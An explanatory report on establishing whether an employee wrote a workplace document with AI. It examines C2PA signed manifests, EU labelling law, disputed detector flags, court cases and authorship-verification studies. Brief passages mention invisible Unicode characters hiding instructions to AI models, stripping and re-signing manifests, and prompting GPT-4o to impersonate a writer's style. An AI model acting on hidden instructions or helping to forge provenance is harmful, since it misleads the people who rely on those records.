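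If the analyst copies a whole signed email into a program that keeps the invisible characters, the manifest is copied too and the hash still matches. If she copies only the last paragraph, the manifest is included but the hash fails because the rest of the text is missing. The hash also fails if she corrects a single typo. If she pastes two signed texts into one document, it has two manifests, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* reports an error. Encypher, a company that sells signing services to publishers, wrote the text part of the standard. Retyping the email removes the manifest, although a watermark in the words would survive.

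The people who maintain Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, have objected to the method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told the Unicode Technical Committee that it uses variation selectors in a way the standard doesn't allow. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), the committee also discussed fragility and security, and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. Two months later, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that programs display misplaced selectors as missing characters, which readers usually see as empty boxes. They were concerned about security, because invisible characters can hide instructions to an AI model.

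The Unicode Consortium revised its wording on these characters for version 18.0, which it planned to release in September 2026. If software makers adopt the proposal, a signed email could show thousands of boxes at the end. An employer's security filter might also delete the characters as a precaution.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed these statements and that nobody has changed them or the protected content since, but not that the statements are true. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a manifest that attributes an image to a human can be cryptographically valid even when an AI model made the image. The same would apply to a report. If the analyst reads a chatbot's answer on her phone and types it into a signing word processor, the program will correctly record that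 she created a new file and typed every word.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. An employee could also remove a manifest that mentions AI and have another program sign the file again. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes this as a known attack. The new manifest might look unremarkable unless someone had kept the old one to compare.

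A valid C2PA signature doesn't guarantee that the whole file is unchanged, because the hash can exclude parts of it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, calls this weak file integrity. C2PA requires the signing program to exclude only parts that can't materially affect how people interpret the file, and gives an unverified user name as an example of what it may exclude. The name in a file's properties could matter a great deal in a dispute about authorship, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a valid signature covers it.

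The critique adds that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity and that some promotional material has overstated what it can do. An employer should ask a vendor exactly which statements its product signs and what information each statement is based on.

### Why most documents have no manifest

C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, but the best-known applications handle pictures. Leica sold the first consumer camera with it in October 2023, Adobe builds it into its Creative Cloud programs, and AI image generators attach manifests to their output. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* also lists business document software among the early prototypes and products.

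For writing, most available tools seem to be programming libraries and publishing services. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, Encypher's founder, Svilich, describes a product that embeds a signed fingerprint in every sentence of an article. This can help a newspaper show that a sentence came from its site, but not how the journalist wrote it. No widely used word processor appears to sign a manifest each time someone types a memo. Tools that track composition, such as Grammarly Authorship, produce their own reports.

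Even if a report had a manifest, it may have been lost. Screenshots remove it, as do most uploads and format conversions. If each program that handles a report has a 90% chance of keeping the manifest, a report that passes through five programs will still have it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the presence of a manifest is evidence but its absence is not. If 99% of honest reports and 99% of AI-written ones have no manifest, a missing manifest doesn't change the odds that a report is AI-written.

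C2PA has two partial remedies for a file losing its manifest. A company can store a copy of the manifest in a separate repository, and it can put a watermark in the content that links to that copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends this combination for pictures, where a watermark often survives a screenshot. Short office texts have much less room for a watermark.

### Signing the act of writing

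*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes starting the record earlier, by having the camera sign each picture inside a secure part of its processor. A checker then wouldn't have to trust the rest of the device's software, and the manifest would include proof that certified code had handled the picture. The C2PA specification already has labels for data from such a protected area.

A laptop could similarly sign a log of which keys the user pressed and when. This would make it much harder for a program to simulate hours of typing, but it wouldn't stop anyone from retyping a chatbot's answer by hand.

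Cameras have a similar problem, because someone can photograph a screen. C2PA lets a camera attach a depth map, which can reveal that the photo shows a flat image instead of a real scene. The nearest equivalent for writing is the pattern of pauses in a typing log, which separated genuine logs from false ones only moderately well in Condrey's published test. Signing the log would make the timings trustworthy, but the patterns would still be just as hard to interpret.

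A credential that proves a real person is at the keyboard would help even less in a workplace. It could keep bots out of an online forum, but an employer already knows its staff are real people and wants to know where their sentences came from. Hardware signing would also mean recording keystrokes, which would bring the legal duties that apply to monitoring staff.

### The legal duty to mark AI output

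Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can identify them as artificial. Organizations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, must disclose AI-generated text when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news digest from BriefTea, instead gives 2 December 2026. The later date probably reflects extra time for providers whose systems were already on the market in August. Both dates have now passed.

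A code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and Punto Informatico's *AI Act* reported that it had been published by June 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the code's drafters discussed a threshold for text with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of shorter passages.

The law doesn't require C2PA. A provider can attach a manifest to a file, but a chatbot's answer usually reaches the user as text in a window, and the large AI companies have turned to watermarks for such text. Constable and Hadley suspected that C2PA had rushed into its plain-text method because of the approaching deadline, and they expected Microsoft to argue that regulators should exempt plain text from enforcement.

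The deployer's disclosure duty doesn't cover an internal report, even one written entirely by AI, because the organization doesn't publish it to inform the public. The report may still contain a watermark, because the provider has to mark the output regardless of what customers do with it. A company that builds its own text generator for its staff may count as a provider and have to mark the output.

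A published AI-generated report on factory pollution could need a disclosure under the EU AI Act. But the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed, as long as someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, lists four ways publishers may avoid the label. The Act also exempts AI tools from marking text when they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user wrote, so text that AI has only proofread may legally carry no mark.

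The deployer's duty covers only what the organization tells its readers, so it does not give an employer a right to know whether a particular employee used AI.

Other laws vary in whether they cover text. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much AI-generated text and hidden marks in file metadata. California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect in August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text.

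### Whether employers can make signing routine

Supporters of signed records can answer many of these objections in a workplace. An employer chooses the word processor, AI assistant and file storage its staff use, whereas on the open internet nobody has to sign anything and websites strip the records. The employer could require all of these tools to make manifests, set its checking software to trust its own certificates, and keep a copy of every manifest. The manifests would then fill in part of each declaration, and a missing one would be unusual enough to ask about. Svilich argues more generally for replacing statistical evidence with mathematical proof of origin.

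This is a good argument for recording permitted AI use. If the company's assistant reworded two paragraphs, the manifest can show which ones without relying on the analyst's memory. An automatic record of the rewording would also help protect her if a detector falsely flagged her work.

Signed provenance is much weaker as a way to catch people who break the rules, because they can use AI outside the company's software. As an invented example, suppose 25% of rule-breakers use the company's own assistant and leave a record of it, 10% lose the manifest, and the other 65% copy AI text from a phone and get a clean manifest. Among honest writers, suppose 1% have a record that wrongly suggests forbidden use, 4% lose the manifest and 95% have a clean one. A record of forbidden use is then 25 times as common among rule-breakers as among honest writers, and a missing manifest is 2.5 times as common.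 But a clean manifest is only about 1.5 times as common among honest writers as among rule-breakers, so it does little to clear anyone. The weakness remains with other figures as long as most rule-breakers can avoid the company's software.

An employer with this much control over its software also has less need for signatures, since it already holds the version histories and the AI service's logs. Dartmouth's committee relied on the college's ordinary Claude logs, and whether anyone had signed them didn't affect the case. Signing matters more when the person checking a record doesn't trust whoever kept it, as when a client wants to know how a consultancy wrote a report.

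An employee might also fear that her employer has altered the record. A signature wouldn't reassure her if the employer holds the key, because the employer could sign a false version. A time-stamp from an outside authority, which a C2PA manifest can carry, would help her more because it shows that the file existed by a certain time. If the analyst time-stamps Monday's draft, nobody can later claim that she made it up after the accusation, though they can still ask where she got the words.

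## What checking does to the people checked

Checking can harm people even when the method is sound. An accusation can damage a writer's reputation or lose them work whether or not it is true, and writers who fear one may change how they work. Most documented cases involve freelancers, students and guest columnists, and few involve employees.

A few of the accused cleared their names, some admitted using AI, and many cases remain disputed. We can't tell from these cases how often accusations are false, because an admission settles a case, while an innocent writer can rarely prove that she used no AI.

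### Freelancers and students, 2023 to 2024

The strongest case of a proven false accusation is that of William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis. According to Faitel's *More Human Than Human*, he failed a history exam in 2023 and had to face the university's honor court because GPTZero had flagged his answers. He cleared his name with the exam's edit history in Google Docs and by showing that GPTZero also flagged the Book of Genesis and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. The edit history was the stronger evidence because it was about the exam itself. Language models have seen the famous texts many times, so a detector that measures predictability will probably flag them.

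Freelancers had nobody to appeal to. In 2024 Gizmodo's *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway* described Kimberly Gasuras, a news reporter of 24 years who also wrote for companies through the platform WritersAccess. The platform warned her that the detector Originality had flagged her work. She denied using AI and got no reply, and a few months later WritersAccess suspended her account. A copywriter called Mark lost a client of three years, and 90% of his income, after a detector gave one of his articles a score of 95%. He had sent the client the timestamped Google Doc he drafted it in.

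Both cases are disputed. Gasuras could offer only her word as evidence, and nobody independent examined Mark's document, although the same kind of evidence cleared Quarterman. Other writers told Gizmodo that platforms had required them to use Grammarly, then dropped them over flags they thought it had caused.

Good detectors make fewer errors now, so these stories are a poor guide to how often writers are falsely flagged in 2026. But several writers also had to argue with clients who misread the scores, and that could still happen with any detector. When the Gizmodo reporter tested his own article, Originality returned "70% Original" and "30% AI". The 70% was the tool's confidence score that a person wrote the article, but a client could easily conclude that a chatbot had written nearly a third of it.

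In a more recent complaint from public relations, *My op-ed was flagged as AI. It wasn’t*, Farr writes that a Canadian publication refused an opinion piece because a detector had flagged it. She and her client had written it together on a video call while she shared her screen. Unlike most accused writers, she had a witness who could vouch for her, but this is still her own account.

### The Wall Street Journal articles

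The best-known dispute over labels began with the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, whose public database let readers look up Pangram's label for individual articles. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth (2026) describes how James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal ran three of his newspaper's opinion pieces from the database through Pangram's website.

| Writer | Label in the database | Taranto's result | What the writer told him |
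|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output back |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human | Doesn't use AI; shows drafts to friends |
| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted AI-edited text back, but has stopped |

Two of the three results showed less AI than the database had, and the third showed more. Three articles can't show how often labels change, and Saphier's account partly supports the flag on her piece, so Taranto went too far in thinking these differences were enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram. Pangram may also have updated its detector between the two scans, or Taranto may have pasted in slightly different text. Even so, Spencer had a public label that he denied and that Pangram's website no longer gave. An employer that relies on a score should save the exact text, the date and the detector's version,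 or it may be unable to reproduce the score when the employee challenges it.

Jenna Russell, the study's lead researcher, told Taranto that her team reported overall trends and accused nobody. But anyone could search the database by article, and Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, was publicly naming journalists whose work his product had flagged. A study of a whole industry can therefore lead to accusations against individuals. A company that scans old reports to estimate its base rate could also lead to them if it keeps the names.

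In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer describes how a reader accused him of using AI for a passage of about 300 words. Pangram scored the passage 100% AI with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram scored it 100% human, also with high confidence. He could also split the flagged passage into pieces that Pangram scored as human.

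Pangram's method probably explains part of this. Its default windows are roughly 300 words long, so the passage on its own would fill a single window and score either 0% or 100%. In the full essay, the windows would start and end in different places and mix the passage with the surrounding text. The window length would also explain his second test, in which he added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 of his own and Pangram scored the result 100% AI, although only 23% of the words were. Managers should therefore scan whole documents rather than search for a paragraph that scores badly.

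DeBoer denies the accusation that he used AI, and neither score can settle it. He paid for a Pangram license to investigate, and points out that he has no boss and a long reputation, advantages that a 22-year-old at her first job lacks.

### Columnists who admitted using AI

In August 2026 the debate shifted from whether writers had used AI to what they had used it for. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran 310 guest pieces from three leading American newspapers through Pangram, which labeled ten "AI" and another 40 partly AI. At the false-flag rate in the newspaper study, fewer than one of the 50 flags would be wrong. But the labels don't show whether AI wrote a piece or edited it.

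Several writers gave their own accounts, most of them collected in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom cases. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova.

| Writer and outlet | Pangram score | What AI did, by the writer's or outlet's account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Druckenmiller, The Wall Street Journal | 100% | Helped write the piece, though he rejected some suggestions | The paper defended him |
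| Ricardo Hausmann, Financial Times | 79% | Condensed a longer draft | The paper added a note that this broke its rules |
| Zvezdelina Stankova, San Francisco Standard | About 33% | Helped edit a piece on which she spent about 80 hours | A post about the score drew nearly three million views |
| Jo Tarnawsky, Crikey | None reported | Proofread and in some cases suggested better phrasing | The site removed four articles |
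| Cath Ellis, Sydney Morning Herald | None reported | Turned her notes and earlier writing into early drafts | The paper removed the article |

Pangram was right about the first three in that AI had worked on the wording. Whether AI had done too much depended on the outlet, as it did for Schnell at Dartmouth. Crikey admitted it had never sent Tarnawsky its rules. Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, faced no penalty for a piece that scored 100%, while Tarnawsky lost four articles over help that a polishing-only rule might allow.

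The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended this difference. According to Talking Biz News, he said his staff may not let AI draft a column, but outside contributors aren't professional writers and can still offer readers something of value. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and the paper's union were worried about the precedent.

Dhawan (2026) complains in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire* that the penalty for AI writing depends on who you are. The novelists Mia Ballard and Jerry Falade lost book deals after accusations they had not admitted, while H.M. Wolfe kept a seven-figure deal after firm denials, with the help of loyal fans. These cases are all disputed and don't show who was telling the truth. An employer would have the same problem if it disciplined junior staff over detector flags but accepted a director's explanation.

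### Few documented cases involve employees

The documented cases of employees losing their jobs or positions mostly involve invented facts. In March 2026 the technology site Ars Technica fired Benj Edwards, a senior AI reporter, over quotes that a named engineer had never said. Edwards had used ChatGPT on the engineer's blog post while unwell and had not checked the quotes against the original. The Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist over invented quotes and sources. The publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of its Irish business, from a fellowship after a reporter found unverifiable quotes in 15 of his 53 blog posts.

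Tobitt lists all three cases, and none depended on a detector. Editors could show a quote was false by asking the person quoted or reading the original, and Edwards and Vandermeersch admitted their errors. In law, too, cases that end in sanctions tend to involve fake citations.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an employer dismissing a permanent employee on a detector score alone. The nearest account is an anecdote in TechRound from Sasha Berson, whose company, Grow Law, works with law firms. A firm nearly scrapped an article that an in-house writer had produced from research and drafts, because a detector scored it 92% AI. Berson names neither the firm nor the detector.

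The lack of cases doesn't prove that such dismissals are rare. Employers keep disciplinary matters private, and people who leave often sign confidentiality agreements, as some of the freelancers who spoke to Gizmodo had. There is hardly any evidence either way for consulting firms and public bodies. Staff are also in a more confusing position than guest columnists, because executives push them to find uses for AI while clear rules are still lacking. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* describes this in the media industry.

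### How writers change their habits

Some writers now run their own work through detectors before anyone else does. Gasuras began after her first warning, but she still lost her account. In *I Asked AI Why My Work Was Getting Flagged as AI-Written*, Ani (2025) recalls that a client asked her to check her work in 2023, when she wasn't using AI, and it was flagged. A commenter on Farr's article wrote that he now routinely runs his copy through detectors and rewrites it until it passes.

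Others change how they write. Farr describes colleagues wondering whether a piece is too polished, or whether to remove certain punctuation. Saphier stopped pasting in AI-edited text. That may suit a newspaper columnist, but an employee who stops using a permitted tool out of fear loses help her employer meant her to have, and the loss is greatest for employees working in a second language.

These are all anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured how many employees change their style, pre-check their work or avoid permitted tools because of detectors. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers worry a false flag could ruin their reputation before they can disprove it. That worry makes such changes plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

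Self-checking also makes a detector less useful to the employer. If honest and dishonest writers both revise until the score falls, a low score shows only that someone revised the text. An employer that wants people to write naturally should tell them that a score won't count against them without other supporting evidence.

### What research on workplace monitoring found

There are firmer numbers on electronic monitoring at work, such as call recording and computer tracking, though not on authorship checks. In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar published a meta-analysis that pooled 70 samples of workers from earlier studies. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Both correlations are small, each accounting for about 1% of the differences between people. The correlation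 with performance was −0.01, which is practically zero.

Daniel Ravid and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2023 from 94 samples with about 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found that it raises stress whatever form it takes. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. This supports telling staff in advance which records the employer keeps and when it will read them.

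Monitoring may even encourage the behavior it is meant to stop. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, American workers who thought they were being monitored cheated more on a task than workers who did not think so. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they feel watched. Siegel and colleagues also found a weak correlation (0.09) between monitoring and behavior that harms the employer.

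These findings apply best to software that logs every keystroke. An ordinary version history is different because the program keeps it anyway, it helps the writer, and usually nobody reads it. Many of the studies concern work where the employer counts output, such as handling calls or entering data, while a writing log is supposed to show where the words came from. In a 1995 data-entry experiment by John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb, monitoring made skilled typists faster and less skilled ones slower. Writing a difficult report is more like an unpracticed task than fast typing, so monitoring might well slow it down, but that is a guess.

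These averages don't reflect the serious harm an accusation can do to the few people accused. An employer could find only a slight rise in stress across its staff even though one person lost her job after being wrongly accused.

### What happens when nobody checks

Leaving AI use unchecked also harms people, including some who never used it. Russell and colleagues found that AI-generated news articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims, false details that a model makes up. AI may not be the only cause, because newsrooms that publish unedited AI text may also do less fact-checking.

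AI errors can harm both the people misquoted and the clients who pay for the work. Emily Bell, a journalism researcher, learned that Vandermeersch had published words she never said, and in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) she argues that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 to the Australian government after an academic noticed that its report cited works that don't exist. The original report had not disclosed that Deloitte used generative AI.

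Colleagues do much of the extra checking. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers, 40% said that in the past month they had received AI-made work that looked finished but lacked substance. They estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. The recipients were guessing that AI had produced the work, so some may have blamed a chatbot for a colleague's own poor writing.

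Fake authors also make life harder for honest newcomers. Business Insider removed 38 essays over doubts about who had written them or whether they were true. After the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under a made-up person's name, its opinion editor wrote that he now had to treat new writers with suspicion.

Catching most of these failures required checking facts or identity, not who composed the sentences. A phone call would have exposed the invented quotes, and the Mississippi editor grew suspicious when an invoice didn't match the author's name. An employer mainly worried about errors reaching clients should check sources first, whoever or whatever wrote the text.

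Checking authorship most directly protects writers from being undercut. Someone who spends two days writing a report under a ban on AI competes with a colleague who generates the same report in ten minutes and signs the same declaration. Jonathan Gillham, Originality's chief executive, told Gizmodo that without detectors more people would compete for writing jobs and pay would fall. His argument holds where the client wants human writing, but detectors would not have helped Gasuras with the clients who had openly replaced her with ChatGPT before anyone accused her.

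### The best case for detectors, and their makers' warnings

Detectors are at least more consistent than editors' instincts. When the Sydney Morning Herald explained what looked like AI in Ellis's article, it cited groups of three, short contrasting sentences and unnecessary jargon, which plenty of people write without help. A good detector seldom flags prose that a person wrote unaided. In August 2026, one correctly identified AI use in several columns whose writers had not disclosed it.

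Spero argues in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) that readers shouldn't have to spend time on newsletters that nobody bothered to write. Substack, a newsletter platform, now lets readers scan posts with Pangram. Its co-founder Chris Best says that doubt about what is real hurts all writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully. Requarth, a critic, had argued that detectors were useful only for studying large groups of texts, but after talking to independent computer scientists he accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text. He still doubts that the companies' error rates hold up in everyday use.

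Detector makers advise caution. Spero accepts that Pangram makes both kinds of error and that the percentage of AI text is hard to estimate, Nieman Lab reports. Pangram's 2024 technical report strongly discourages using its score alone to decide academic cases. Turnitin gives similar advice about students, and told NPR (2025) that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching every AI text. A Florida school district that uses Turnitin's detector uses the score to start a conversation, not as a basis for grades.

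Gillham thinks professional writers are safer than students because they produce more work, which gives the detector more chances to get it right. DeBoer wants accusers to examine a writer's whole output. A pattern across fifty reports is better evidence than one flag, but checking more work doesn't protect someone whose natural style sets off the detector.

Originality's terms of service are stricter than Gillham's argument. Requarth notes that they forbid customers from using a result in any way that could legally or materially affect the person it is about, and that they give employment decisions as an example. A manager who disciplined an employee over an Originality score would therefore break those terms.

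## Deciding a disputed case

When a detector flags a report and the author denies breaking the rule, someone has to decide whether the author broke it, usually without proof either way. The courts that have reviewed such decisions mostly looked at how the organization reached them. The clearest example is a student's case against a university in New York.

### The Newby case

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, handed in a history essay in November 2024. By his account, a tutor from the university's support program had helped him. Turnitin's detector scored the essay 100% AI-generated, and his professor gave it a zero. The Supreme Court of Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name, decided the case in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026).

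Newby said that when the professor asked whether he had used Grammarly, he denied using it to write the essay. The professor reported that Newby denied AI had fabricated the essay but said he did use Grammarly. Both accounts could be true, because Grammarly corrects commas and also generates text.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university's integrity officer still found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible". Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

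The court annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. It held that the professor's email undermined the accusation and that Newby never had the adviser Adelphi's own rules entitled him to. The officer had also ignored the parents' detector results, and Newby's appeal was not a real one because it went to the person who had made the decision. The court did not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* says the court found that he had not used AI. The court also did not say that a detector score can never support a finding.

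The same legal claim wouldn't work in most workplaces. New York courts require private universities to substantially follow their own rules, but private employers in most of the United States can dismiss people without proving a reason. Managers can still easily make the same mistakes by asking an ambiguous question, skipping over evidence that helps the employee, or hearing an appeal against their own decision.

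### From the allegation to the appeal

The investigator should start by writing down the rule and the alleged breach, in a sentence each. "You used AI" is too vague for the analyst who reports on late deliveries to answer, so the investigator could write "our policy allows AI for polishing only, and we think it wrote your section on causes". If the investigator can't state the rule, the company needs a clearer policy before it accuses anyone.

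The next step is to secure the records before anyone speaks to her: the version history, the company chatbot's logs, the exact text the detector scanned, and the date and version of the detector. This preserves evidence that might clear her as well as evidence against her. Nobody should paste the report into a public chatbot for a second opinion. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a British tribunal ruled in 2026 that uploading confidential material to an open AI tool effectively makes it public.

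The investigator then shows the employee all the evidence and gives her time to prepare. She should be allowed to bring someone to the hearing, which is a legal right for employees in Britain. The hearing should begin with an open question, such as which tools she used and for what, and she should be free to challenge the detector. Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, recommends letting students do this and treating a flag as a lead to follow up.

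Her written reply may be partly AI-written, but that wouldn't show whether she used AI to write the report. Since 20 October 2026, Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has required people to say when they used generative AI to prepare a document and to confirm that witness evidence reflects what the witness knows, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

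Independent evidence is easier to find after the hearing, because the employee's account shows where to look. If she says she drafted the section on a train, her phone may still have the draft. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes an American law student accused of using AI on an appellate brief. She had extensive records of eight weeks' work, along with her instructor's feedback, and the school dropped the case. The University at Buffalo told the journal that its instructors must have evidence beyond the detector's result to prove a case.

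Someone other than the accuser should decide the case and give written reasons. A manager who had no earlier part in the case should hear any appeal. A small firm may have to pay an outsider to do it.

The University of Minnesota did most of this before it expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student accused of using AI in an exam. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that he had months of notice, an advocate and a hearing at which both sides questioned witnesses. The panel relied on the graders' reading of his answers and on irrelevant sources, missing citations and his inconsistent testimony, not on a detector. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026, but reviewed only whether the university had followed its procedures and had substantial evidence. The ruling doesn't establish that Yang used AI, and the graders' reading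 was probably weaker evidence than the panel thought.

### Asking the author to explain the work

Someone who worked out an argument can usually explain the choices behind it. The most useful questions are about those choices, such as why the analyst blamed the haulier instead of the warehouse, or which explanation she dropped. The investigator can then ask her to extend the work, for example by saying whether she would make the same recommendation if the company left out the week of the strike.

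Judges have noticed the gap that such questions can expose between a person's writing and their understanding. Law Gazette reports that a British claimant seemed to have written her statement and submissions with ChatGPT. Her documents addressed the issues, but her spoken arguments were vague, and the judge doubted that she understood her own claim. *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement* (didlaw, 2025) describes another case, in which the tribunal accepted that a claimant whose first language was Greek had used AI for her witness statement. The tribunal considered this when weighing her evidence but did not throw the statement out. The two cases show that a conversation can add to what a text reveals, but they don't show how often an interviewer would be wrong.

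An honest author may answer questions about her report badly because she wrote it four months ago and has forgotten it, because she is frightened, or because she speaks less fluently than she writes. If three people shared the drafting, she may never have seen the calculation behind someone else's paragraph. One safeguard is to ask her similar questions about an undisputed report of the same age. If her answers about that one are just as vague, her vagueness about the disputed report is weak evidence that she didn't write it.

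A dishonest author can also do well in the interview, either because she studied the AI's text beforehand or because she knows the subject well enough to have written the report herself. The interview is better evidence of whether she understands the work than of who wrote it, so it is most useful when the employer is mainly concerned with her skill or her responsibility for errors.

### Comparing the text with earlier writing

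Forensic linguists call this authorship verification. A program compares the disputed text with writing that is certainly hers and, in many methods, with writing by other people. It then gives a score, usually the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

score = log (probability of this evidence if she wrote the text / probability if someone else did)

A score above zero supports her, a score below zero counts against her, and a score near zero is inconclusive. Some methods first replace the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, so that two reports on late deliveries don't look alike just because they share a subject.

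In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could fool six such methods. They gave it samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. The samples included emails by 76 employees of Enron, the former American energy company. The methods rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence request. One reason was that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than real people do. But the methods were least confident about the emails, the samples closest to office writing.

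The emails also showed a weakness in one method, LUAR. It rejected GPT-4o's imitations 69% more often than it rejected genuine emails by the wrong person. Even if it rejected every imitation, it must have accepted at least two in five of those genuine emails, so it would often miss a report that a colleague had ghostwritten. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate people better.

A mismatch in style between a disputed text and an employee's earlier writing doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. The cause could be a template, a co-author, an editor, permitted polishing, or a comparison of formal reports with casual emails. Before using a style comparison, the employer should test it on pairs of old documents by the same employee and count how often it wrongly finds a mismatch.

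The latest AI models can sometimes name an author without being given samples of that person's writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 unpublished peer reviews from ICML 2020. Accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. An earlier model, Opus 5.5, did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown, and most employees would be unknown too.

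### Experienced human readers

Some people are very good at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to label 300 articles, half written by people and half by AI. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing or editing was wrong about one article, an AI text they took for human.

Four other readers, who rarely or never used AI for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is about as accurate as guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the experienced readers' 4.4. Some took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. A manager who feels certain that a report "sounds like ChatGPT" may be no more accurate, and neither may a panel of examiners whose experience nobody has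 tested.

Even experienced readers were unreliable individually. Across all 300 articles, they wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human texts, and one wrongly flagged 30% in a single batch. Another caught none of the 30 AI articles that the model had been told to disguise. The readers noticed different things, such as invented quotes or overused words, so the vote corrected many individual mistakes. An employer would therefore need several experienced readers, working separately and without knowing the detector's score. At the study's rate of $2 per reader per article, five readers would cost $10 per short document.

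The panel flagged none of 150 human articles, but with a sample that size, its true false positive rate could still be close to 2%. All the articles were under 1,000 words, and the human ones came from professional American publications. None was a human draft that AI had polished, so the study doesn't show whether readers could enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing.

Results outside that setting are less clear. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two people judged whether answers to an online survey were AI-generated. Their agreement score was 0.718, where 1 is perfect. They passed 11 respondents that the study's other checks had flagged, and suspected six that those checks had cleared. The paper suggests that human judgment worked fairly well mainly because few respondents were trying to hide their AI use.

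AI models can now do much of what the expert panel did. In Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's tests, GPT-4o caught at most 78% of the AI articles, even with a guide to the experts' clues. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon was about as accurate as Pangram, catching 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagging one of 9,687 human ones. Gemini also quotes the passages behind its verdict, which gives an accused employee something specific to answer. But a model's reasons can be wrong. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before modern chatbots as proof that a text was human. When they did so for human-planned texts with AI prose, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

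These models can also judge who had the ideas, separately from who wrote the sentences, which matters to an employer that allows staff to polish their work with AI. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99% of the texts where AI had written or edited a human's material, and credited AI with the ideas in 89% of fully AI texts. But the documents came from public test collections, so accuracy may differ on workplace documents. Models also tend to treat precise facts and technical detail as signs of human ideas, so they could wrongly credit a person with the ideas in a report that a chatbot wrote from the company's own delivery data.

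### Combining the evidence

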